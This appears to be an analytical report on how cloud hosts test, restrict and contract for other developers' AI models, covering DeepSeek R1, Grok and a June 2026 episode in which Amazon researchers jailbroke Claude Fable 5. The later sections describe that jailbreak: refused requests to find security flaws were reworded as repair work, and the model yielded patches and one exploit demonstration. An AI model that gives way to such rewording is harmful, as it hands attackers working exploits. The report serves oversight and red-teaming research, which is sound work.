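Smith may have been referring to MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 that Microsoft retrained and released under a separate name. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced it for Microsoft, describe changes to the model's training rather than its code. They trained R1 further on about 350,000 examples covering topics it had avoided and 110,000 safety examples. The retrained model answered 99.3% of test prompts on those topics. On the 320 HarmBench prompts, attacks succeeded against it less than half as often, on average, as against R1. When they asked for a romance-scam script, R1 supplied one labelled as educational, while the retrained model refused.

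If Smith did mean MAI-DS-R1, his answer could mislead a customer who used the ordinary R1. Microsoft offered the retrained model alongside DeepSeek's versions, so customers had to know about the safer model and choose it. AppSOC's results suggest that Microsoft hadn't changed the behaviour of the R1 that AppSOC tested on Azure. The warning Microsoft still had on R1-0528 in December suggests the same about that version.

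### Grok 4 and its successors

Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Microsoft red-teamed the model throughout July 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025). An unnamed source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models as soon as they come out, but it prepared to offer Grok 4 to a small group of customers first. Customers in a limited release use the model for real work, which may reveal faults that testers missed, and those faults affect fewer people than they would in a full release.

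Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reported that Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all customers in September 2025. It is unclear whether xAI had fixed the faults by then or Microsoft had decided that its filters could contain them.

Microsoft disclosed much more about the next model. When it announced Grok 4.1 Fast on 27 February 2026, it warned that the model might be more likely than others to produce explicit or harmful content (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). In the catalogue entry for one variant, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, Microsoft said it had found the model "less safe" than the others it evaluated and sold directly, with a significantly higher rate of successful jailbreaks. Microsoft also published benchmark results and a chart comparing the model with others.

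Microsoft still sold Grok 4.1 Fast, but on stricter terms than R1. It required customers to use Azure's content filter, which they could opt out of with R1. It also added a safety prompt, a set of instructions sent with each request, which customers can't switch off. These measures have limits, since many jailbreaks work by getting a model to ignore its instructions. Microsoft conceded that the required safeguards would "probably not mitigate all the risks" and told customers to run their own tests before using the model in a finished product.

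This is an unusually frank warning about a business partner's product. Microsoft also chose to let customers take on a risk that it had measured and could not remove. A bank with a testing team can probably manage that risk, but a small company that picks the model for its low price may not read the warning, let alone repeat the tests.

### Did any host act on Grok's sexualised images?

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok's account there to undress real women and children in photographs. Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). On 14 January, X announced restrictions on editing images of real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

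Those restrictions came from Musk's companies. We don't know whether a cloud host also acted, because a host could have pressured xAI in private. Publicly, Microsoft kept adding Grok models. Its February announcement of Grok 4.1 Fast didn't mention the images, and *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced another model in April.

Microsoft had a reasonable argument for treating the cases separately. The Grok 4.1 Fast variant in its catalogue can read images but produces only text, so customers couldn't have used it to make the pictures that caused the outcry. But the episode was evidence about how xAI handles risk. A host that tests only the model under review would miss that evidence, even though it may depend on the same developer to fix the next fault.

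### Do the hosts' safety frameworks cover other companies' models?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each published a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will handle the most dangerous capabilities of advanced AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies features that such documents share, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting deployment. A host that applied its framework to every model it sold would be committing to withhold any model, including another company's, that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards.

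Amazon makes no such commitment. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon". Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to an international disclosure scheme, describes the company as "both a developer and deployer of AI" but concentrates on Amazon's own Nova models. Amazon can test other developers' models, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the safety framework doesn't require it to.

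Microsoft's wording could more easily cover other companies' models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) refers to risks that arise when Microsoft "develops and deploys AI technologies". However, that phrase describes the company's wider governance programme, so it doesn't establish that the framework's thresholds apply to a model like Grok. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves risks that don't threaten national security or large-scale public safety to the wider programme. Most of the problems Microsoft reported with Grok 4.1 Fast, such as explicit and hateful content, would fall under that programme.

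That wider programme may therefore matter more for the models Microsoft distributes. Microsoft has rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, the programme's central set of rules, to separate its duties when building a model from its duties when deploying one, according to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026).

Smith told the Senate that OpenAI's models also went through a joint deployment safety board, where Microsoft and OpenAI decided together whether a model was safe to release. Microsoft then reviewed its own products built on the model, such as its Copilot assistants. A joint board lets a host influence the decision before release, when a developer can still delay a model without cutting off customers.

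Google's framework comes from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, which uses it to assess Google's Gemini models. It is unclear whether Google holds the Claude and GPT models on its cloud to the same thresholds.

### Repairing a model or removing it

When a test finds a fault in a closed model, the developer can retrain it and supply the new version to every host. Until then, a host can delay the listing, limit who gets access or add filters, as Microsoft did with the Grok models.

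The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. It may have no reason to respond to a host's complaints. In that case, the host has to filter the model's inputs and outputs, retrain the model, as Microsoft did with R1, or remove it from the catalogue. Retraining takes expertise and computing power, and the host has to repeat it for each new version it wants to improve.

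Customers can still run a delisted model elsewhere, without the host's filters or monitoring. If the model is only somewhat less safe than its rivals, keeping it with strong filters could therefore prevent more harm than removing it. This argument is weaker when customers can switch the filters off, as Microsoft allowed with R1. It fails if the model's files contain malicious code, because the host would be distributing that code.

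Microsoft chose to list the later DeepSeek models with a warning. A catalogue warning is most useful to people choosing a model. Someone using an application built on R1 may never learn which model it runs on, and has to trust that the company behind it read the warning and acted on it.

### How much of the testing is public?

Microsoft's entry for Grok 4.1 Fast gives customers a comparison and a clear conclusion. In its January 2025 announcement about R1, Microsoft only assured them that the model had been tested. The public knows about the Grok 4 red-team reports mainly from an unnamed source's two-word description. Without the prompts, the number of attempts and the failure rates, outsiders can't tell a thorough review from a quick one.

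Hosts have good reason to withhold some details of their tests. Releasing a working jailbreak would help attackers, especially before the developer has fixed the fault. But a host could publish failure rates by type of harm, and how long people spent on manual testing, without revealing any successful prompts.

Outside checks have been narrow. AppSOC tested one model on one cloud, and its comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions is useful because it didn't rely on Microsoft's figures. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies' written commitments and gave the median company 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. Because these scores are based on what companies promise in their frameworks, they don't show how well a host tests its models.

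Governments may be able to examine models more closely. Microsoft has agreed to give models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft will also work with the UK's AI Security Institute on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. But if CAISI's tests cover only Microsoft's own models, they won't check the company's reviews of models from DeepSeek or xAI.

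## What do the contracts allow each company to do?

When a host finds a fraud ring or a jailbreak, its contracts determine much of what it can do next. The customer's contract with the host covers access, payment and monitoring. It also binds the customer to the developer's usage policy, the rules on what people may do with the model. A separate distribution agreement between the host and the developer allows the host to sell the model.

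The customer contract and the usage policy are public, but the distribution agreements are mostly secret. This makes it much harder to establish what Anthropic can require of AWS than what AWS can do to a customer.

### What the customer agrees to

AWS's terms of 1 October 2026 classify other companies' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *Bedrock third-party model terms apply* that a customer who uses one of these models accepts that model's terms. An insurer that uses Claude on Bedrock therefore has to follow Anthropic's rules as well as AWS's, even if it has never dealt with Anthropic.

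Anthropic can change its usage policy without AWS rewriting its contract, and ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy* concludes that such changes bind Bedrock customers automatically. For example, if Anthropic banned a technique that security firms use to test passwords, a firm could be in breach of its AWS contract the next day. A company that uses models from five developers has to track five policies as well as AWS's own. ConductAtlas reached its conclusion in May 2026 from an incomplete copy of AWS's terms, but the October wording is consistent with it.

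The customer contract includes the developer's rules, so the host can enforce them under that contract. AWS can investigate and suspend a Bedrock customer that breaks Anthropic's policy, without having to show that anyone broke the law. Google also enforces Anthropic's terms for the version of Claude it manages, and Microsoft can suspend customers who misuse the OpenAI models it runs. In each case the host controls the account, so a developer that wants to stop a particular customer has to go through the host.

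Anthropic has more direct control over Claude in Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, because it operates both services and can refuse a customer's requests itself. The cloud company still handles login and billing, so it could also end the customer's access.

AWS revised its terms at least three times between late July and early September 2026, according to ConductAtlas. On 2 September it removed a reference to the agreement that had governed data transfers to Anthropic, although customers still had to opt in before using Anthropic's models. AWS may have been preparing to review Fable 5 traffic itself, which it was doing by October. It also added to the terms that abuse detection in Kiro, its coding tool, includes storage and possible human review when a customer picks certain models.

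Some powers to suspend customers are unrelated to the usage policy. In August, AWS introduced a project-based service in which customers who set a spending limit agree that AWS may suspend them when they reach it. This could help a customer whose credentials have been stolen by limiting how much the thief can spend before anyone notices.

### Who can act on a problem with Claude on Bedrock

The table shows how AWS and Anthropic divide these powers on Bedrock, and where the public record runs out.

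| Action | AWS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a customer | Can suspend one who breaks the rules or ignores an abuse report | Doesn't control the account; unknown whether it can require AWS to act |
| Retrain the model | Depends on Anthropic | Can retrain it and supply a new version |
| Change other safeguards | Can add filters and classifiers | Can set conditions, such as human review for Fable 5; unknown whether it can veto AWS's filters |
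| Withdraw the model | Can stop offering it; unknown how much notice it owes Anthropic | Disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June 2026; its rights in ordinary circumstances are unknown |
| Demand information | Can ask the customer to investigate and reply within 24 hours | Receives no customer content; unknown what AWS has to tell it |

AWS has clear powers over its customers. The gaps mostly concern what AWS and Anthropic owe each other. When the fault is in the model, those obligations matter most.

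### The secret distribution agreements

The best public source on Anthropic's contracts is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026) describes the 33 attached exhibits by type in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease, two office leases and a document on matching donations. Rijo lists no agreement to distribute Claude.

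Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish. SEC rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and that isn't material. The missing details include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of computing capacity tied to Amazon's.

Investors can therefore read Anthropic's office leases but, as far as Rijo's list shows, not the terms on which AWS sells its models. Some of those terms may be in the blacked-out passages or in a contract with a different title. Without them, outsiders can't answer several basic questions:

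- Does AWS have to tell Anthropic when it finds a jailbreak, and how quickly?
- Can AWS go to a government before Anthropic has had time to respond?
- Does Anthropic have to fix a fault by a deadline?
- Can Anthropic make AWS suspend a customer?
- How much notice does either company have to give before it withdraws a model?

The contract terms could change what a host does. If AWS had to report jailbreaks to Anthropic within a day, failing to do so would breach the contract. If a confidentiality clause covered AWS's test results, AWS might need Anthropic's consent to share them with anyone else. The same questions apply to Microsoft's and Google's agreements with developers.

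We can infer a little from what the companies do. Developers can attach safety conditions to distribution, as the review requirement for Fable 5 shows. Those conditions can change within months, as they did when AWS's reviewers replaced Anthropic's.

### What Anthropic told investors

Sales through cloud hosts accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's revenue for those six months was $16.29 billion, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, so sales through hosts came to about $7.8 billion, or $43 million a day. The host bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, so withdrawing a popular model would quickly become expensive for both companies.

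The hosts' share of this money may have grown. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus, estimates that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar they collected for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's fees to "channel partners", a group that includes the hosts, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase alone equals about 35% of sales through hosts, although other partners received some of it.

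Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that customer verification varies by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep malicious users out, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that people might get around its classifiers and monitoring, or that someone might disable them by accident. Companies use the risk section of a prospectus to list almost anything that could go wrong, so these warnings don't show that the problems have occurred. But the verification warning fits Bedrock, where AWS decides who gets an account.

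In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned investors that something similar could happen again. A government order can therefore take a model offline at once, whatever notice the host and the developer have promised each other.

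The prospectus is more specific about how Anthropic can end its contract to buy computing capacity from AWS. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 or pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. This contract doesn't cover the sale of Claude on Bedrock, but it makes it very costly for Anthropic to leave Amazon after a dispute over a safety report.

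### The money between Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and Anthropic has promised to spend several times that amount on Amazon's cloud. The dates below come mainly from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which quotes Amazon's quarterly reports, and from press accounts of the prospectus.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion |
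| Third quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2025 | Amazon invested $8 billion in convertible notes, a form of loan that can turn into shares |
| April 2026 | Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more; Anthropic pledged to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Amazon invested $5 billion of the $20 billion, which left $15 billion available |
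| October 2026 | Anthropic disclosed the minimum of $110 billion that it has to spend on AWS |
| November 2026 | Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each |

Mint gives a lower figure for the amount invested, $13 billion, with an option to invest $20 billion more. Both versions total $33 billion, so Mint's figure probably leaves out the $5 billion that Amazon invested in the second quarter.

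The remaining $15 billion becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon's money helps Anthropic grow, and Anthropic spends much of what it earns and raises on Amazon's chips and data centres. Critics call such arrangements "circular deals".

Changes in Anthropic's value have greatly affected Amazon's accounts. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's Anthropic holdings at $74.2 billion, based on investors' February 2026 valuation of Anthropic. In the second quarter, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion after new investors paid a higher price.

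After the share sale, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the cloud companies' stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the $83 price.

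Google's other financial ties to Anthropic are about as large as Amazon's. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. It must also pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing, whether or not it uses the capacity.

### Influence without votes

Amazon can't use its shares to make Anthropic fix or withdraw a model, because they carry no votes. It also has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer. Google's shares carry no votes either. A company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

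The hosts can still put commercial pressure on Anthropic. They supply much of its computing capacity and decide how prominently to display Claude in their catalogues. Anthropic warned investors that hosts might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing. It also described moving its work to other providers as "costly" and "time-consuming". Anthropic would therefore have reason to listen if Amazon asked for a stronger safeguard, even without a contract requiring it to.

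Microsoft and OpenAI have had a more formal arrangement, the joint deployment safety board that Brad Smith described to the Senate in May 2025. If either company could block a release, Microsoft had more power over OpenAI's models than Amazon is known to have over Claude. Both companies stood to earn money from the models the board approved, so it was not an independent check. Smith described the board before OpenAI's models came to Bedrock in June 2026. If it still works the same way, AWS now sells models that Microsoft, one of its main rivals, helped to approve.

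### Why a host has mixed reasons to report a fault

Anthropic describes the cloud companies in its prospectus as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". A host that finds a serious jailbreak could therefore gain or lose in several ways by reporting it.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic gives it a reason to keep bad news quiet. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon and $1.8 billion to Google, so a 10% fall from the $83 offer price would cost them about $16 billion and $15 billion on paper. But an attack that used an unrepaired jailbreak could lower the price much further. An investor's best option is often to tell the developer quickly and privately, so it can fix the fault before anyone else learns of it.

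A host loses fees when a model it distributes goes offline, and it has to deal with customers whose software has stopped working. It also has to answer to those customers if it knew about a dangerous fault and kept selling the model. The host may recover some of the lost fees, because a Bedrock customer who can't use Claude may switch to an OpenAI model on the same service.

Amazon's income from supplying computing capacity is better protected. Anthropic owes AWS the minimum whether or not customers use Claude, so a short withdrawal would have little effect on what AWS eventually receives. A long one could matter more, since Anthropic has warned that slower growth could strain its finances and increase its risk of defaulting under its financing agreements.

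Amazon might benefit from a public report because it sells competing models, and a company that loses access to Claude for a few weeks might try one of them. Amazon could therefore be tempted to exaggerate a fault, or to go to a government when a private message would be enough. Its 14.7% stake probably weakens this temptation, since the stake was worth about $158 billion at the offer price and a few weeks of extra sales would be small by comparison. But an employee whose job is to sell Amazon's models may care more about those sales than about the value of the stake.

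Amazon already had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic when it reported the Fable 5 jailbreak in June, so a large investment doesn't always stop a host from reporting a safety problem. Amazon's reason for reporting it can't be inferred from these interests.

Anthropic also has mixed motives when it receives such a report. Admitting that a fault is serious could mean withdrawing a model and losing revenue, and some of Google's funding for Anthropic depends on revenue targets. The report also comes from a competitor that Anthropic says has "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". If Anthropic distrusts the host's motives, it may share less about the model's known weaknesses, which would make the host's next round of testing less useful.

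## What happened when Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within two days, Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak and Amazon's chief executive had raised it with the US government. On 12 June, a government order led Anthropic to switch the model off for all customers worldwide, and it stayed off until 1 July.

Anthropic has published its account of these events, while Amazon has said almost nothing. Much of the other information comes from unnamed officials and people close to the two companies, who disagree about who asked for what and when.

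### The launch and Amazon's test

Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that Anthropic's own testers, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private companies spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic warned at the launch that narrower ones were likely to exist.

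Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also relays a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. These included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But a source close to Anthropic told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

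Amazon was one of the first Glasswing partners and sold Fable 5 through Bedrock. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that it is unclear why Amazon's researchers decided to test the safeguards. Amazon hasn't published their report, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She has given the most detailed description of it.

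According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but the researchers got patches when they reworded the request as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

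A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a patch also shows where the flaw is. A thief with a copy of the same code could use a patch written for a bank's programmer to break into any bank that hadn't yet installed it. The test scripts can also be used for either repair or attack, because programmers usually check a repair by trying to trigger the flaw, as an attacker's program does.

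This ambiguity may explain why accounts of the output vary. On 12 June, Anthropic described a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. A Wall Street Journal report relayed by iClarified (2026) found no evidence that the researchers had got Fable 5 to write working exploit code (code that takes advantage of a flaw). But on 30 June, Anthropic wrote that the model had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The later account is probably more reliable, because Anthropic had by then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the admission didn't help its case.

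### From Amazon to the Treasury

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but they give no date. They describe researchers testing a newly released model, and the finding reached the White House on 11 June, so Anthropic had it for at most two days before the government did, and possibly for only a few hours. A developer could reproduce a simple jailbreak and send a considered reply in two days, but after a few hours it might not have found the right person to read the report.

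Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials that day about something else. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought up the jailbreak, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of the danger of AI-assisted hacking to the financial system. Jassy told him about the jailbreak the same day, but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's most advanced models.

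In this version, Amazon went to the government almost by accident. The contact sounds more deliberate in Axios's report, which says Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source quoted by Politico, who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. It is unclear whether the government had also asked for the tests.

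These accounts could all be true. Officials might have asked for Amazon's opinion during the scheduled call, and Amazon might have sent its report that evening. But a host that answers a government's question is in a different position from one that volunteers a complaint about a business partner. The sources who described the call as a coincidence were familiar with Amazon's side, and Amazon had reason to avoid looking like an informer. One of its engineers told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking the company had "snitched".

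Amazon said in a public statement that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. At a later House hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report about Jassy, according to S&P Global.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which didn't name them. Nellis, writing for Reuters, also described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. It is unclear whether the other companies had tested Fable 5 themselves. Their calls would be strong evidence that the safeguards were weak if each company had discovered the problem independently, but would add almost nothing if they were all about Amazon's discovery.

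### The 90-minute demand

National cyber director Sean Cairncross called a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Accounts of what followed on Friday 12 June differ.

An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the effort lasted nearly 24 hours, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. But an Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no earlier sign that the government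 saw Fable 5 as a threat.

The 24-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the timeline. Twenty-four hours before the order was late Thursday afternoon, and Axios reports that Amazon shared its findings that night. For the figure to be right, officials would have had to contact Anthropic almost as soon as Jassy had spoken to Bessent. The Decoder places the 90 minutes after the written order, but it seems more likely that they started with the 1pm call, because Axios's source was at or close to the company. If so, the deadline passed at 2:30pm and the government waited almost three more hours before acting.

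The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. It required the company to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in France. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10pm.

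The order to ban foreign users was poorly suited to a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Amazon's technique, while a British hospital would have lost access. The ban makes more sense if the government was worried about who had the model.

Customers had no time to prepare. A software company that had moved its code reviews to Fable 5 on Wednesday would have had to move them again by Saturday morning. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, still worked. The shutdown also removed Fable 5 from Bedrock, so Amazon lost a product it had sold for only three days.

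### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

On Saturday, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version in a post on X. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei said the risk wasn't serious and refused. Politico reported that Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision.

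Anthropic doesn't dispute that it kept the model online until the order arrived, and says it considered the jailbreak minor. According to Politico, Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. The companies' and officials' sources therefore agree that he declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. It is less clear that he refused to repair it. Anthropic trained a new classifier after the order, and neither side has said whether Anthropic offered to do so on the Friday.

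Nobody could have built and tested that repair in 90 minutes. The only quick options were to take Fable 5 offline or to send many more requests to Opus 4.8, which already answered some of the prompts that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Sending all coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days would have fixed the vulnerability without affecting people who used Fable 5 for other work. It is unclear whether either side suggested this.

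### Did officials explain the threat?

Anthropic complained on 12 June that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. The company said the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. Officials could reply that they had spent hours talking to Anthropic about it.

Anthropic clearly knew which jailbreak was at issue, because it had seen a demonstration of the technique and had a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Moussouris had apparently read the report by then too, because she wrote that nobody had expected an export control when Anthropic shared the report with her. But Anthropic had no written explanation of why this technique made the model a threat to national security, or of what it would have to change to get the order lifted.

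As of 18 June, the government had given the public no official explanation, according to Duncan (2026). That day, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the administration to request one and to ask whether other AI companies should expect the same treatment.

### The suspicion about China

The fullest account of the China claim comes from Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A person familiar with the matter told him the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group, how it got access or how the White House found out. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

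The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. Nolan wrote that Semafor, Albergotti's outlet, had reported that the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, and Financial Express wrote that it may have done so. Albergotti's updated article describes only suspected access to Mythos. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a group with access to Mythos would have had little need for a Fable 5 jailbreak. No public evidence shows that anyone used the technique in an attack.

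The suspicion might have concerned the South Korean telecoms company on the Glasswing list. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic several weeks earlier to cut off a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic quickly did so. News reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. If officials had this company in mind, they used the June order to address both Amazon's discovery and an older dispute about who could use Mythos.

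### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first round of talks failed. Officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. Many AI security experts say no company knows how to build such safeguards.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington to meet White House officials |
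| 16 June | The talks ended without a deal |
| 18 June | Politico reported that the two sides were working on an agreement to restore access |
| 26 June | The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services |
| Early July | Fable 5 began to return on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry |

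Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the government was concerned about who had access as well as the jailbreak, because Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to known American organisations, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

The talks went better after the first week. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic executives, including chief compute officer Tom Brown, negotiated directly with federal agencies. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that the two sides had made "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Trump, who had once called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company", said Amodei had responded "very responsibly".

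Customers who used Fable 5 through a cloud host waited longer to regain access than Anthropic's direct customers. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to restore access on the three clouds "as quickly as possible", and it was still rolling the model out there in early July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

### How much did the jailbreak give an attacker?

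Anthropic tried to answer this by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had identified. All of the models that Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic tested at least eight, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Claude model. It concluded that the technique had exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart.

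If these results are right, an attacker gained almost nothing from the outputs in the report, because a model already on the market would have produced the same ones. But the results come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale. Its announcement doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much help the testers gave it. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on the fiftieth.

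The tests also can't rule out that the technique would have revealed something worse in other code. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so they knew the answers in advance. That is a sensible way to check whether a safeguard holds, but it provides little evidence about whether the same rewording would get Fable 5 to find a flaw that only Mythos could find. Anthropic may have tested this separately, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

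Moussouris went further than Anthropic, arguing that the researchers hadn't bypassed a safeguard at all, because defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her to read the report, but she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an excerpt posted by Willison (2026).

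About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". The letter is better evidence about what rival models can do than about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

Anthropic later published a list of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers should allow or block. The list classes debugging and repairing simple or known flaws as benign, which supports Moussouris. However, it puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Anthropic expects to block, and Amazon's researchers had obtained one demonstration of an exploit. The safeguard failed in that case, even if Haiku 4.5 could also produce the same result.

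### The new classifier and its cost

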